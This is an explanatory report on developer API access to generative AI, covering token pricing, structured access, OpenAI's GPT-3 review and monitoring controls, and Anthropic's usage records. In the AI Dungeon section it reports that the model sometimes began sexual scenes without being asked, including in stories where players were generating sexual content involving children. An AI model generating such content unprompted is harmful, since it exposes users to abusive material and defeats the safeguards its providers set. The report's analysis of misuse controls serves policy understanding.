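# Developer access to generative AI: how it spreads capabilities across industries, and the safety questions it raises

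## What developer access is and why it spreads AI quickly

Developer access lets firms and programmers build on a generative AI model that another company has trained. Generative AI systems produce text, computer code, images or sound in response to instructions. Training a leading model takes specialised chips, a large research staff and a budget that few organisations have, so most firms that use these models rent access instead of training their own. When the ordinary software at a billing office or law firm has to read a document or answer a question, it sends the job over the internet to a company that runs a model.

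Developers reach a model through an application programming interface, or API, which lets one piece of software make requests of another. The provider is the company that runs the model and sells access to it, and a downstream developer is a person or firm that builds a product or internal tool on it. OpenAI, the American company that later released ChatGPT, opened an API for its GPT-3 model in 2020, partly for commercial reasons and partly out of concern about misuse. By 2026 all the leading American providers sold API access. An account that lets a small firm adopt AI within days is just as useful to a fraudster, which raises two questions: whether developer access speeds the spread of useful AI, and whether providers can keep it from speeding misuse at the same rate.

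### One request, there and back

Suppose a wholesaler receives invoices as plain text and wants to record the supplier, date and amount of each in its accounts. Its programmer signs up with an AI provider, which issues an API key, a long secret string that works as a password for software. For each invoice, the wholesaler's program creates a request containing the key, the name of a model, the invoice text and an instruction to return the three items.

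An automated system on the provider's computers checks the key and whether the account is within its limits. The provider may also run the text past a classifier, a smaller automated system that blocks requests it judges dangerous. If nothing stops the request, the model produces an answer one token at a time. Tokens are the units of text by which providers count and charge, and each is about three quarters of an English word. The provider may check the answer too, then sends it back with a count of the tokens used. Anthropic's *Pricing*, the price list for its Claude models, gives a sample count of 105 tokens in and 239 out. At the October 2026 price of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, those tokens would cost about an eighth of a cent.

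The provider can therefore see the text of each request and response, which account sent the request, when, and how much text there was. If the wholesaler has turned the model into a product for its own customers, the provider sees the wholesaler's account but not necessarily the person typing. The provider also can't track an answer after sending it. The text of a request is weak evidence of its purpose, because a request to look for flaws in a program may read the same whether the sender means to repair the program or break into it.

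A provider can act on what it sees by refusing a request, suspending a key, or capping the number of requests an account may make. Anthropic has three standard tiers of such caps, and a customer who needs more must talk to its sales staff. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), a study of what it takes in practice to use an AI system, counts these powers among the advantages of an API, since the provider can identify users and block them at any time. It also lists drawbacks: keys can be leaked or stolen, customers who send confidential material expose it to monitoring, and the model behind a product can change without notice. High charges for large volumes of output can deter malicious users, as the paper notes, but they also deter honest ones.

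An API is one of several ways to use a model, and they differ mainly in who holds these controls. With a chat product such as ChatGPT, the provider builds the page or app and a person types into it, which is convenient for single questions but impractical for processing a million invoices. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, takes a task described in words, then reads and changes files and runs tests by itself. Each step sends more text to the provider's model, so one instruction from a programmer can lead to a long series of requests and actions.

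Cloud companies also resell models. Amazon and Google offer Claude models on platforms they operate and bill for themselves. Anthropic also runs services that customers buy through Amazon's and Microsoft's marketplaces. These arrangements appeal to firms because they can add a model to a cloud account they already have. When the cloud company operates the service, though, the model's maker is one step further removed from the customer.

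Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, run them and alter them. Its maker cannot see requests made on other people's machines or take the model back. Developers may therefore be able to switch to an open-weight model when a provider closes its API, but large ones are expensive to run. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, took at least eight high-end chips, even at reduced numerical precision. The chips would cost about $200,000, not including servers. Smaller models run on a personal computer. Many people who want to use large models rent them from a hosting company, often through an API, and that company, rather than the model's maker, can then monitor and block them.

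### A large cost paid once

Developer access makes economic sense because training a model costs far more than each use of it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites estimates of at least $4.6 million in computing for GPT-3 in 2020 and up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. The provider pays this cost once. Each later use requires a small amount of computing, and the customer pays for that plus a margin that goes towards the cost of training.

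A little algebra shows how much this changes for the customer. Write F for the cost of training a model, c for the cost of running it once, v for what one use is worth to a firm, and n for the number of uses the firm has for it. Training a model of its own pays only if

n × (v − c) > F.

With an API the firm pays a price p for each use and a one-off cost I for connecting its software and testing the results, so the condition becomes

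n × (v − p) > I.

Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that each use of a model leaves a firm ten cents better off, whether the firm trains the model itself or connects to a provider's API. If training costs $100 million and connecting costs $20,000, the firm needs a billion uses to break even on its own model but only 200,000 with the API. Many firms have 200,000 documents to process, but almost none has a billion. The provider recovers its training cost from all its customers together, so no single industry has to be large enough to justify a model.

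A million invoices at 2,000 tokens each come to 2 billion input tokens. Reading them costs $2,000 at one dollar per million tokens, the price Anthropic listed for Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2026. Output tokens cost more than input tokens, but answers of 100 tokens each add only $500. A firm that can wait for its results pays half, because Anthropic discounts batch work by 50 per cent. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reported that OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper of the two models, that September at the lower price of ten cents per million input tokens and fifty cents per million output tokens. The table compares the cost of the same job at these prices and at two prices from early 2025 that Solaiman and colleagues recorded.

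| Model and date of price | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One million invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, early 2025 | $10.00 | $30.00 | $23,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, early 2025 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $7,500 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, October 2026 | $1.00 | $5.00 | $2,500 |
| GPT-6 Luna, September 2026 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $250 |

The four models are not equally good, and list prices alone are a poor guide to how fast a given quality of work is getting cheaper. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a September 2026 report from the research group Epoch AI, estimates this using five benchmarks (standard tests, here of mathematics, science and games of skill). It compares the cheapest way of reaching a given score at different dates, and finds that the cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative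 technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a shorter account, describes one of the steeper declines. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent.

The price of a given level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate has slowed to under fivefold a year. This affects how quickly AI spreads, because a firm can save a lot by waiting a few months for a new capability to become affordable, but each additional year of waiting saves it less.

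*The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year, lower than the figure of 13, and cites earlier estimates from about threefold to a thousandfold, depending on the test and the level of performance. The price is clearly falling, but the exact rate is uncertain. Roodman and Bye acknowledge that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Nils Lehr, a reader commenting beneath their article, objected that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall may come from subsidy rather than better technology. The distinction hardly matters to a customer deciding this year whether to automate its invoices, but it would if the subsidy ended. None of these figures includes the wages of whoever checks that the model has read the amounts correctly, a cost that may fall much more slowly.

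### A general-purpose technology

Economists use the term "general-purpose technologies" for inventions, such as electricity, that change many industries over a long period. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, a review by Baily, Byrne and colleagues published in spring 2026, lists three characteristics of these technologies: people adopt them widely, they lead to further inventions, and the core technology keeps improving, which starts the cycle again. The classification matters because an ordinary invention raises productivity growth only until everyone has it, whereas a general-purpose technology can keep doing so for much longer.

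They find suggestive evidence that generative AI has all three marks. Surveys show adoption rising, though estimates of its level differ widely. The follow-on inventions they count include ChatGPT itself, which gave a chat interface to models that people had previously used through code or a sparse web page. They also include what the paper calls system interfaces, which connect models to other software and hardware, such as a toolkit from the chipmaker Nvidia that helps robots navigate. Better algorithms, better chips and richer data have improved the technology.

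APIs affect each of these characteristics, perhaps follow-on invention most. Someone who knows a clinic's paperwork can build a tool for it without knowing how to train a model, and the provider doesn't need to know that the clinic exists. APIs also spread improvements, because when a provider releases a better model, a customer can often switch by changing a name in its requests and repeating its tests. But cheap access removes only one of several obstacles. In case studies of information, healthcare, finance and electricity, Baily and colleagues report that regulation, skill shortages and the cost of adoption still hold firms back, and that some attempts to use generative AI have so far disappointed.

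### The access effect and the performance effect

Capabilities would spread even if no provider sold access, because training gets cheaper. Pilz and colleagues set this out in a small formal model. A developer invests i dollars in computing. The price of hardware determines how many operations those dollars buy, a function written f_h, and the quality of the algorithms determines what performance p those operations yield, written f_a. Together,

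p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i),

where f_c is what they call compute efficiency. Both components improve with time, so the same investment buys more performance in each period than in the one before.

The investment needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls over time, so more and more developers can do it. This is called the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance achievable with a given investment also rises, which is called the performance effect. Everyone benefits from this, including those who were already ahead.

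Together, these two effects mean that a new ability appears first in the models of the largest investors. Later a mid-sized company can train a model with that ability, and eventually an individual can. By then the largest investors have moved on to newer abilities. Their lead shrinks only where better performance stops being useful, as happened with reading handwritten digits, which software has done with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s. Extracting a date from an invoice probably has a similar ceiling, and a cheap model will soon do it as well as anyone needs. But in a contest, a small advantage can decide the outcome. Pilz and colleagues give financial trading and litigation as examples, and the race between those who repair software flaws and those who exploit them seems to be similar.

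All this assumes that developers can use only the models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues say so, and when they relax the assumption, they treat APIs as another way for people with little computing power to get advanced capabilities. Leaving APIs out is reasonable in a paper about training costs, but it makes a large difference to how fast capabilities spread. With an API, the middling company and the individual can buy Capability X by the token as soon as the provider sells it, without waiting for training to become cheap.

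Pilz and colleagues want governments and leading developers to use the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to prepare defences. But general release, which means offering a model to any paying customer in supported countries, can shorten that time from years to weeks. However, a provider can restrict or withdraw what it sells through an API, which is impossible with knowledge of how to train a model or with parameters that thousands of people have downloaded.

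### Why misuse may grow too

Solaiman and colleagues observe that as more people can reach a system, both the number who can benefit and the number of potential malicious users go up. A rough scheme helps to separate the parts of the problem. It is this report's own, a piece of bookkeeping and not an established model:

expected harm = users × share with harmful aims × marginal risk × chance of not being stopped

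Marginal risk is the harm that access to a model adds beyond what the same person could already do with other tools. It is small for a fraudster who wants a passable letter in a foreign language, because translation software has existed for years, but it may be considerable for someone of modest skill who wants to find an unknown flaw in a widely used program.

Suppose, for illustration, that a service has a million users and one in 10,000 of them means harm. Access adds an expected $10,000 of damage for each of those 100 people if nobody interferes, and the provider stops half of them. The expected harm is then $500,000. With ten million users and no other changes, it rises to $5 million, and the provider would have to stop 95 per cent of the malicious users, rather than half, to bring it back to $500,000.

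The benefits have also grown tenfold, so on these figures the ratio of benefit to harm is unchanged. A provider that found this ratio acceptable at a million users has no new reason to object at ten million. This is the best argument for wide release, but it holds only if other factors stay constant and benefits elsewhere can outweigh the harms. Either condition may fail. The first users of a restricted service have usually been vetted, so the share with harmful aims may rise as access widens. And for a very severe harm, such as a cyberattack on a hospital network, people care about how often it happens, regardless of how much useful work the same model does elsewhere.

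Controls act on every term except the first. Vetting customers lowers the share with harmful aims. Leaving a dangerous ability out of a model, or offering it only to selected customers, lowers the marginal risk. Monitoring, classifiers and account blocks lower the chance that an attempt at misuse gets through. The terms are not independent, because a blocked user may return under another name or switch to an open-weight model, and the few users who evade every control are likely to be the most skilled. The scheme also leaves out people who cause harm unintentionally, for example by building a product carelessly.

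Disputes over release tend to center on marginal risk, because the risk a model adds depends on what it is compared with. If a rival's model can already do the same thing, a provider can argue that its own adds almost no risk. That argument may be correct each time. But when every provider compares its model with the others, each release can look harmless while malicious users become able to do more and more.

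### Structured access

The idea of letting people use a model without giving them the model itself is older than GPT-3's API. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) proposed central access licensing, in which people would use certain abilities at a central location, under terms and conditions, while the underlying code stayed private. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) developed the idea into a general account of how to release AI safely.

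Shevlane starts from the fact that a model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that people can use. He argues that publishing only part of the file works poorly because no amount of information allows only the good uses. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers released without the last piece of code needed to produce text, since its replies were often offensive. Users could not generate any text without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had a working chatbot. People who receive information can also share it, and nobody can take it back. If people instead use the model as a tool, its owner can limit what they do with it and withdraw their access.

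For this to work, the provider needs two sorts of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Some are built into the software, through the model's training or filters on its output. Others are procedures. For example, a provider that does not want its model diagnosing patients can leave the medical knowledge in and turn away customers who plan to use it for diagnosis. Controls on modification and reproduction stop people from removing the use controls or building a copy without them. An API makes both sorts of control easier because the user never has the model file. A customer can still copy a model by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them, a technique called distillation. Shevlane suggests request quotas as one check against this.

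Tight control also has drawbacks, which are easier to overlook than misuse because they consist of things that do not happen. The scheme above does not count them, so a provider could reduce its expected harm to zero by having no users. Solaiman and colleagues warn that a provider that chooses users by their field of expertise may miss contributions that nobody foresaw. Shutting out whole countries denies their people the benefits and can leave their skills behind those of people elsewhere. Filters also block some harmless requests, and these false positives can drive honest customers elsewhere.

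The objection Shevlane takes most seriously is that if a few companies decide who may use the most capable models and for what, they gain a power nobody chose them to hold, and they have a commercial interest in how they use it. He answers that publishing models would not give the public that power, because each user would be free to do as they like with the technology but would have no say over what others do with it. He also doubts that people with little power would gain most from unrestricted access, since many AI tools, including those for monitoring employees, favour whoever already has legal authority, data and money.

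Both points are fair objections to the claim that openness by itself spreads power evenly, but they do not show that providers should decide who gets access. Shevlane in effect concedes this, because he proposes placing structured access within a wider system in which governments or independent bodies set the standards for who gets what kind of access. A company that decides alone whom to admit has adopted the controls he describes without the outside standards that were meant to make them legitimate.

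## GPT-3, 2020 to 2022: access granted one application at a time

In February 2019, before it sold access to any model, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs. It released only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model for spam or disinformation. It then published larger versions in stages and the complete model late that year, having found "no strong evidence" of misuse, as the technology news site VentureBeat reported.

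GPT-3 was much more capable, and OpenAI kept its parameters private. On 11 June 2020 OpenAI opened an API to a limited group of customers in what it called a private beta. A developer sent the model some text and received a continuation. A few examples in the request were often enough to show the model what to do, so the same model could summarise complaints for one firm and draft advertisements for another.

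At the launch, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the model. The income would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. An API would also let smaller businesses use a model that only large companies could have afforded to run. GPT-3 needed more than 350 gigabytes of memory according to VentureBeat, several times what the best AI chip of the time held. Finally, OpenAI could respond to misuse by changing or ending a customer's access. Safety and revenue both favoured an API, so it is hard to tell from the decision which mattered more to the company.

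Eight companies had tried the API before launch. Algolia sold search software to websites, Quizlet made study tools, and Casetext provided legal research to lawyers. MessageBird ran messaging services for businesses, and Sapling made a writing assistant for customer-service staff. The others were the discussion site Reddit, the mental health service Koko, and the companion chatbot Replika. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, a graduate school in California, also had access and worked with OpenAI on possible misuse.

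### The dispute over open release

Critics had already attacked the decision to withhold GPT-2. One of them, the Stanford researcher Hugh Zhang, separated destructive technologies, such as chemical weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing, in *OpenAI* (2019), an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient. Society has to restrict access to destructive technologies, he argued, because knowing about them doesn't protect anyone, whereas a forged photograph loses much of its power once people know how easily anyone can make one. On this view, publishing GPT-2 would help protect the public by making readers more sceptical.

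Zhang also argued that secrecy would stop other researchers from checking OpenAI's results or building on them, and that other laboratories might become secretive too. He accepted that a short delay could be sensible if OpenAI committed to a release date. His argument is strongest for propaganda that depends on many people believing it, and weaker for spam, which can be profitable even if almost every recipient ignores it.

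The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, was more concerned with who had made the decision. It argued that withholding models would further concentrate AI research, which already depended on computing power that few institutions had. EFF also rejected OpenAI's comparison with "responsible disclosure", the practice of keeping a software flaw secret until its maker has fixed it, because nobody could fix the public's vulnerability to fake news in the same way and OpenAI had set no date for full release. EFF wanted academics to have the whole model and a wider group of experts to take part in such decisions.

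OpenAI replied in 2020 that an API widened access, because few people could have run GPT-3 even if they had been free to download it. This was a reasonable argument for small businesses. It was less convincing for researchers, who could test the model's answers through an API but could not examine its parameters. OpenAI set up an academic access programme, but by September 2020 the programme had tens of thousands of applicants, and OpenAI was starting with a very small number of them. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, also obtained an exclusive licence to the underlying technology, which strengthened the objection about concentrated power.

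In a March 2024 comment to the US government, OpenAI (2024) accepted part of the critics' case, writing that open-weight models help academics study how models work internally and let users adapt them and run them on their own devices. It had published some models itself, including Whisper, which transcribes speech. But it defended keeping its strongest models behind an API, because this had allowed it and Microsoft to cut off hackers working for foreign states.

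OpenAI concluded that the best American AI ecosystem would include both approaches. Like Pilz and colleagues, it expected the abilities of the leading models to spread widely eventually and urged governments to prepare defences. The lack of visible misuse after GPT-2's release supports Zhang's view only somewhat, because OpenAI could not see what people did with their copies.

### From the waiting list to a live product

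The controls on GPT-3 put into practice much of what Shevlane would later call structured access. Developers first joined a waiting list. Educative's *Accessing the OpenAI API*, a lesson for programmers, describes a form where people gave their background and their reasons for wanting access. Tens of thousands of people were waiting early on, and OpenAI admitted them in batches.

Once admitted, a developer could experiment but needed OpenAI's approval before launching an application. An application counted as live once more than five people, including colleagues, had received output from it, according to Packt's *Going live*, part of a 2021 handbook for GPT-3 developers. On OpenAI's forum, a developer posting as s1 described a program that used GPT-3 only to pick out musicians' names and match them against a database, so users never saw the model's text. A staff member replied that even this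 required a review.

For OpenAI's pre-launch review, developers had to describe their product and growth plans, link to a LinkedIn profile and submit a video demonstration (Tingiris, 2021, *Completing the pre-launch review request*). OpenAI wanted the video to include at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. It also asked how much text a user could enter, how long the answers could be and what precautions the developer had taken. It typically replied within two business days with an approval, a refusal or more questions.

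The reviewers judged each case individually, paying particular attention to how open-ended the product was. A page where anyone can enter any instruction and receive as much text as they like is almost as useful to a propagandist as an API key, while a tool that turns the name of a shoe into a ten-word slogan is of little use. Developers could make an open-ended product safer by limiting its topics or who could use it, or by having a person check the answers. Some uses remained off limits, and in February 2021 OpenAI clarified that these included generators of tweets or Instagram posts, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026).

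Approved products also had a quota on the number of tokens they could use, and developers had to apply to raise it. The quota limited the damage a spammer could do. It also protected honest customers from large bills, a real concern when the largest GPT-3 model cost about $60 per million tokens. At that price, the 2.1 billion tokens in the million-invoice job described earlier would have cost $126,000.

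OpenAI provided a free content filter that classified text as safe, sensitive or unsafe. It made the filter cautious, accepting a higher rate of false positives. The last control was ending access, which OpenAI would do for harassment, spam, radicalisation, intentional deception or astroturfing (faking grassroots support). A developer who launched without approval could lose the API key without warning, and perhaps the whole account.

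### What developers built

By March 2021, nine months after the launch, more than 300 applications used GPT-3 and tens of thousands of developers were working with it. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported that the model generated an average of 4.5 billion words a day. Many of these developers had no conventional background in AI or software, and some told OpenAI they were programming for the first time.

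The products covered several industries. Viable summarised customer feedback from surveys and support messages. Fable Studio used GPT-3 to write dialogue for a character in a virtual-reality story. Algolia, a pilot customer, built a search tool that answered questions from a publisher's archive. In Algolia's own tests on 2.1 million news articles, the tool answered complex questions accurately four times as often as BERT, an earlier Google model. OpenAI published that result to promote its API, so the result is better evidence that the tool worked than of how much it improved on the alternatives.

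Copy.ai shows how quickly developers could turn access into revenue. Its founders, Paul Yacoubian and Chris Lu, got into the beta in the summer of 2020 and built about five simple products in a month. Writing the marketing text for each one took longest, so they made a slogan generator, announced it on Twitter, and had paying customers within a week. Lu told Asplund, in *Chris Lu, co-founder of Copy.ai, on the future of generative AI*, that the first version was little more than GPT-3 itself and took two weeks to launch.

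Early in 2021, Copy.ai had 30,000 sign-ups and monthly revenue of $53,600, according to *GPT-3-Powered Business Writing Assistant Copy.AI Raises $2.9M* (2021). By that October, it had more than 5,000 paying customers in over 50 countries and $2.4 million in annual recurring revenue, Yacoubian wrote in *Copy.ai announces Series A funding* (2021). *Copy.ai*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, puts annual recurring revenue at $10 million a year later. OpenAI's charges were the company's second-largest cost, after staff.

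OpenAI's rules, and a reviewer's view of acceptable risk, also influenced what the founders chose to build. Lu recalled that OpenAI restricted many uses at the time but was open to short pieces of text, which suited advertising copy. Copy.ai's sales show that two people could start a business on a model they could never have trained, but the company is an unusually successful example, and its sales do not measure how much its customers gained.

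### An approved game and its players

AI Dungeon, a text adventure from the Utah company Latitude, exposed the limits of approving products in advance. Players typed what their characters did, and the model wrote what happened next. The game started on GPT-2 in December 2019 and moved to GPT-3 in July 2020. OpenAI mentioned the game in marketing material. OpenAI also exempted Latitude from the content filter it required of most customers, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021).

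Players could type anything into Latitude's adventure game, so people who were still waiting for API access soon used it to try out GPT-3. Latitude's co-founder Nick Walton, posting as nickwalton00 (2020), explained that GPT-2 wrote the first reply to any custom prompt so that the game would not become a back door to the API.

In April 2021 a new monitoring system at OpenAI revealed that some players were generating sexual stories involving children. OpenAI demanded immediate action, and Latitude rushed out a filter that could flag innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". Players were angry about the false positives and about employees reading their private stories. One player who had exploited a security flaw to download stories found words suggesting sexually explicit content in 31 per cent of a sample of 188,000. Much of that content involved only adults, so the figure does not measure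 the abuse OpenAI was trying to stop.

Latitude later apologised in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*. It had wrongly banned some players, and the model had produced some of the offending text without being asked. Latitude had trained its version on unsafe material, and found that OpenAI's original model contained such material too. In DT Next's *Moral hazard*, an opinion article, OpenAI's former head of product safety also recalled that the AI had sometimes started these scenes itself. The two companies gave different accounts of how the problem was discovered. Latitude wrote that it had learned of published stories of this kind and opened talks with OpenAI, while OpenAI said its own monitoring had found the problem.

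The idea of reviewing applications is not to blame for all of this. Under OpenAI's own criteria, an open-ended product with no filter was high risk, so applying those criteria more strictly might have prevented much of the trouble. But reviewers could assess only the game Latitude described. Someone had to look at the traffic to find out what thousands of players did with it.

### The misuse OpenAI found

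OpenAI had prepared mainly for influence operations, in which governments or political groups spread misleading material under false identities, and for people using Codex, its programming model, to write malware. By March 2022, it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) cites spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies as examples.

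As one of its original safeguards, OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's answers because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. It then ran a pilot study of longer outputs and found that the caps had little effect on how often users broke its rules. It came to think that short posts, which can make misleading material look popular, might be more dangerous.

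OpenAI changed its detection work to reflect the abuse it was seeing. It built classifiers for erotic content, hate, violence, harassment and self-harm, and also used them to filter the training data of later models. It admitted that it had been too lax with GPT-3's training data because it had thought of the model as a research project, and that it had been slow to act where it had no clear policy. Its safety research also had an unexpected commercial benefit, because developers strongly preferred InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions as part of that research.

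These findings come from OpenAI's own records and cover only the misuse it detected. A careless spammer is easier to catch than a skilled propagandist who sends a few plausible requests a day, so OpenAI may have found few influence operations partly because it missed some. It also gave no total from which to calculate a rate. The evidence is stronger for the narrower point that OpenAI had predicted the common forms of misuse badly, so a reviewer working from the same predictions would have asked developers about the wrong dangers.

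### Why review ended

OpenAI relaxed its controls in stages. It abolished the waiting list on 18 November 2021, a change OpenAI (2021) attributed to progress with safeguards, including the content filter and models that followed instructions better. Bakz Awan, who made videos about GPT-3, said in *OpenAI Ends GPT-3 API Waitlist* (2021) that the company had deliberately slowed its growth for safety. OpenAI still reviewed products before launch for almost another year.

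| From | Who could use the API | What a developer did before launching |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | People OpenAI admitted from the waiting list | Submitted the product and waited for approval |
| 18 November 2021 | Anyone in a supported country | Submitted the product and waited for approval |
| 25 October 2022 | Anyone in a supported country | Submitted the product and could launch at once |
| 9 November 2022 | Anyone in a supported country | Nothing, provided the product followed OpenAI's policies |

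During the brief period when developers could launch as soon as they submitted the form, OpenAI required them to include an identifier for each end user in their requests, which let it tell a product's users apart. From November 2022, the company relied on automated and manual monitoring. It expected this to prevent misuse more effectively and cause developers less trouble, according to a notice quoted in the forum discussion *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*.

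An OpenAI spokesperson gave a fuller explanation in TechCrunch's March 2023 article *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*, saying that the company had approved the overwhelming majority of products and that its monitoring had improved significantly within a year. TechCrunch pointed out that OpenAI was also under growing pressure to make a profit after Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment, and that an automated system could admit more customers with less work.

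A high approval rate suggests that each review found little, but the process may still have led developers to design safer products or drop bad ideas before applying, because they knew the rules and had to describe their precautions. OpenAI published neither the number of refusals nor a comparison of abuse before and after the change, so nobody outside the company can tell how much protection it gave up.

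The cost of reviewers may not have been the main obstacle to reviewing applications. The 300 applications in use by March 2021 amount to about eight approvals a week. If a review takes an hour and an employee works 1,800 hours a year, 30,000 submissions a year would need 17 reviewers, which OpenAI could afford, but a million would need more than 550. Each new feature added to a product may also need another review.

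Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so checking 4.5 billion words of output a day would have taken 37,500 people. Only software can monitor that much text, and OpenAI needed it however carefully it vetted products, because an approved product could still have abusive users. Once the software was in place, reviewing every low-risk product, such as a slogan generator, added delay for little extra safety.

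The change also moved risk onto developers, who had previously received an answer before launch. In *New Open AI App Review Process*, a forum discussion from October 2022, one participant remembered long delays under the old system instead of the two days OpenAI had advertised. Others liked the faster process but worried about spending months on a product and learning only after launch that they had misread the rules.

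Review before launch makes more sense where one mistake could be very harmful or where monitoring reveals too little, and providers have since returned to it for such cases. Anthropic offered its Claude Mythos model only to verified users in 2026. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required prior approval for national security and law enforcement uses, and for platforms that give third parties direct access to its models. A firm that only builds a model into its own product does not need approval on that ground. The platform rule addresses a gap in monitoring, since OpenAI may know nothing about a reseller's customers.

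## What companies do with an API: Anthropic's usage records, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI could count the applications that used GPT-3 and the words the model generated, but outsiders could not learn from either number what companies used the model for. A provider can learn more from the requests themselves. In September 2025 Anthropic published what it called a first-of-its-kind study of API traffic as part of the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use the company's Claude models. Further reports followed in January, March and June 2026.

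### How Anthropic sorts requests without reading them

A company's requests may contain contracts, unreleased code or complaints from its customers, so Anthropic's researchers study them without reading them. Claude answers set questions about each anonymised transcript, such as whether the user handed over the whole task (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers then analyse the totals.

Claude classifies the work by matching each transcript to a task in O*NET, a US government database of the tasks people perform in each occupation. The wholesaler's invoices would probably match a clerk's task and count as office and administrative support. Anthropic also sorts transcripts into categories drawn from the requests themselves, such as debugging web applications.

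*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) used a random sample of one million API transcripts from August 2025. They came from customers who together account for about half of the API traffic that Anthropic handles directly. The sample excludes anyone who reached Claude through another company's cloud platform, as well as everyone who used another provider or an open-weight model. If large, cautious firms prefer to buy through a cloud company they already use, the sample contains too few of them.

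Each record is a single request and its answer, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange, so heavy users count for more than light ones. O*NET also describes kinds of work rather than industries. A programmer who repairs a hospital's booking system counts under computing, so a high share for coding could come from software companies or from programmers in every industry.

The results depend partly on which model classifies the conversations. Appel and colleagues classified the same chat conversations from August 2025 with two Claude models. The newer model labelled 49 per cent of them as automated, and the older one 45 per cent. A change of a few percentage points between two reports may therefore come from a change of classifier rather than a change in customers' behaviour.

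Researchers never see small groups of similar requests. In the chat data, Anthropic reported a group only if it contained at least 500 conversations from 250 accounts. Such thresholds protect customers with unusual businesses, but they also hide rare uses, including harmful ones. Anthropic had already excluded chats it had flagged as possible violations of its rules, so the index doesn't measure how common misuse is.

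Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. Anthropic publishes its aggregate data, and in a 2026 pilot it let three outside research groups design their own studies, although Anthropic collected the data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a few laboratories hold most of the data on how people use AI in practice.

### A million requests from August 2025

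Computer and mathematical tasks, mostly programming, made up 44 per cent of the API sample, compared with 36 per cent of conversations in Claude's chat product. Office and administrative tasks came second, at about 10 per cent. Among groups derived from the requests themselves, debugging web applications and resolving technical problems each made up about 6 per cent, and developing and testing AI systems made up another 5 per cent.

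Outside software, customers used the API to write marketing material (4.7 per cent) and to process business and recruitment data (1.9 per cent). Educational use was much less common through the API (3.6 per cent) than in chat (12.3 per cent).

A few tasks accounted for most of the traffic. The least-used 80 per cent of task categories made up only 10.5 per cent of API requests. Chat use was almost as concentrated, at 12.7 per cent, even though chat users are different people with different aims. Appel and colleagues infer that what the models do well matters more than the product people use to reach them.

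They also sorted the transcripts by how people and Claude divided the work. "Automation" means that the user hands Claude a complete task, with or without sending back corrections. "Augmentation" means that the user asks for an explanation, works on something with Claude, or asks for comments on their own work. Automation accounted for 77 per cent of API transcripts and augmentation for 12 per cent, while chat transcripts were split almost evenly between the two.

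Much of that difference arises because an API connects the model to programs, and a program that sends an invoice doesn't need a conversation. The automation label also describes only the exchange with Claude. The wholesaler's request counts as automation even if a clerk checks every amount afterwards, so 77 per cent is not the share of work that runs without people.

Spending data offers a rough check on whether software agents are working around the clock, because their use would then spread into the weekend. Ramp, an American company that issues corporate cards and helps businesses manage their spending, can see when its customers use tokens. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reports that business token use holds steady through the working week and falls sharply at weekends, as card spending does. He and his co-author, Ramp's lead economist Ara Kharazian,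 conclude that people still direct and supervise most of this use. The pattern is good evidence against large numbers of agents running nonstop, but weaker evidence of supervision, because an unsupervised invoice program will also sit idle on a Saturday if no invoices arrive.

### Price and scattered information

Across broad types of work, the more expensive tasks were the more popular ones. Computing tasks cost over 50 per cent more than sales tasks, because they use more tokens, yet they dominated the traffic. To see whether cost still discouraged use among otherwise similar tasks, Appel and colleagues estimated a relationship of this form:

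ln(share of use) = constant − 0.29 × ln(cost per task) + controls

After controlling for broad occupation and how chat users handled the same task, a task that cost 1 per cent more had a share of use about 0.29 per cent lower. A 10 per cent cut in a task's cost would therefore raise its use by only about 3 per cent.

This compares different tasks at one moment, so customers might still respond to a general fall in prices. Appel and colleagues also note that they did not study competition from other providers. Ramp's later figures suggest a stronger response to price. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that the average price of a million tokens fell by 21 per cent in October 2026, while businesses' token spending rose by 2.1 per cent at OpenAI and 0.5 per cent at Anthropic.

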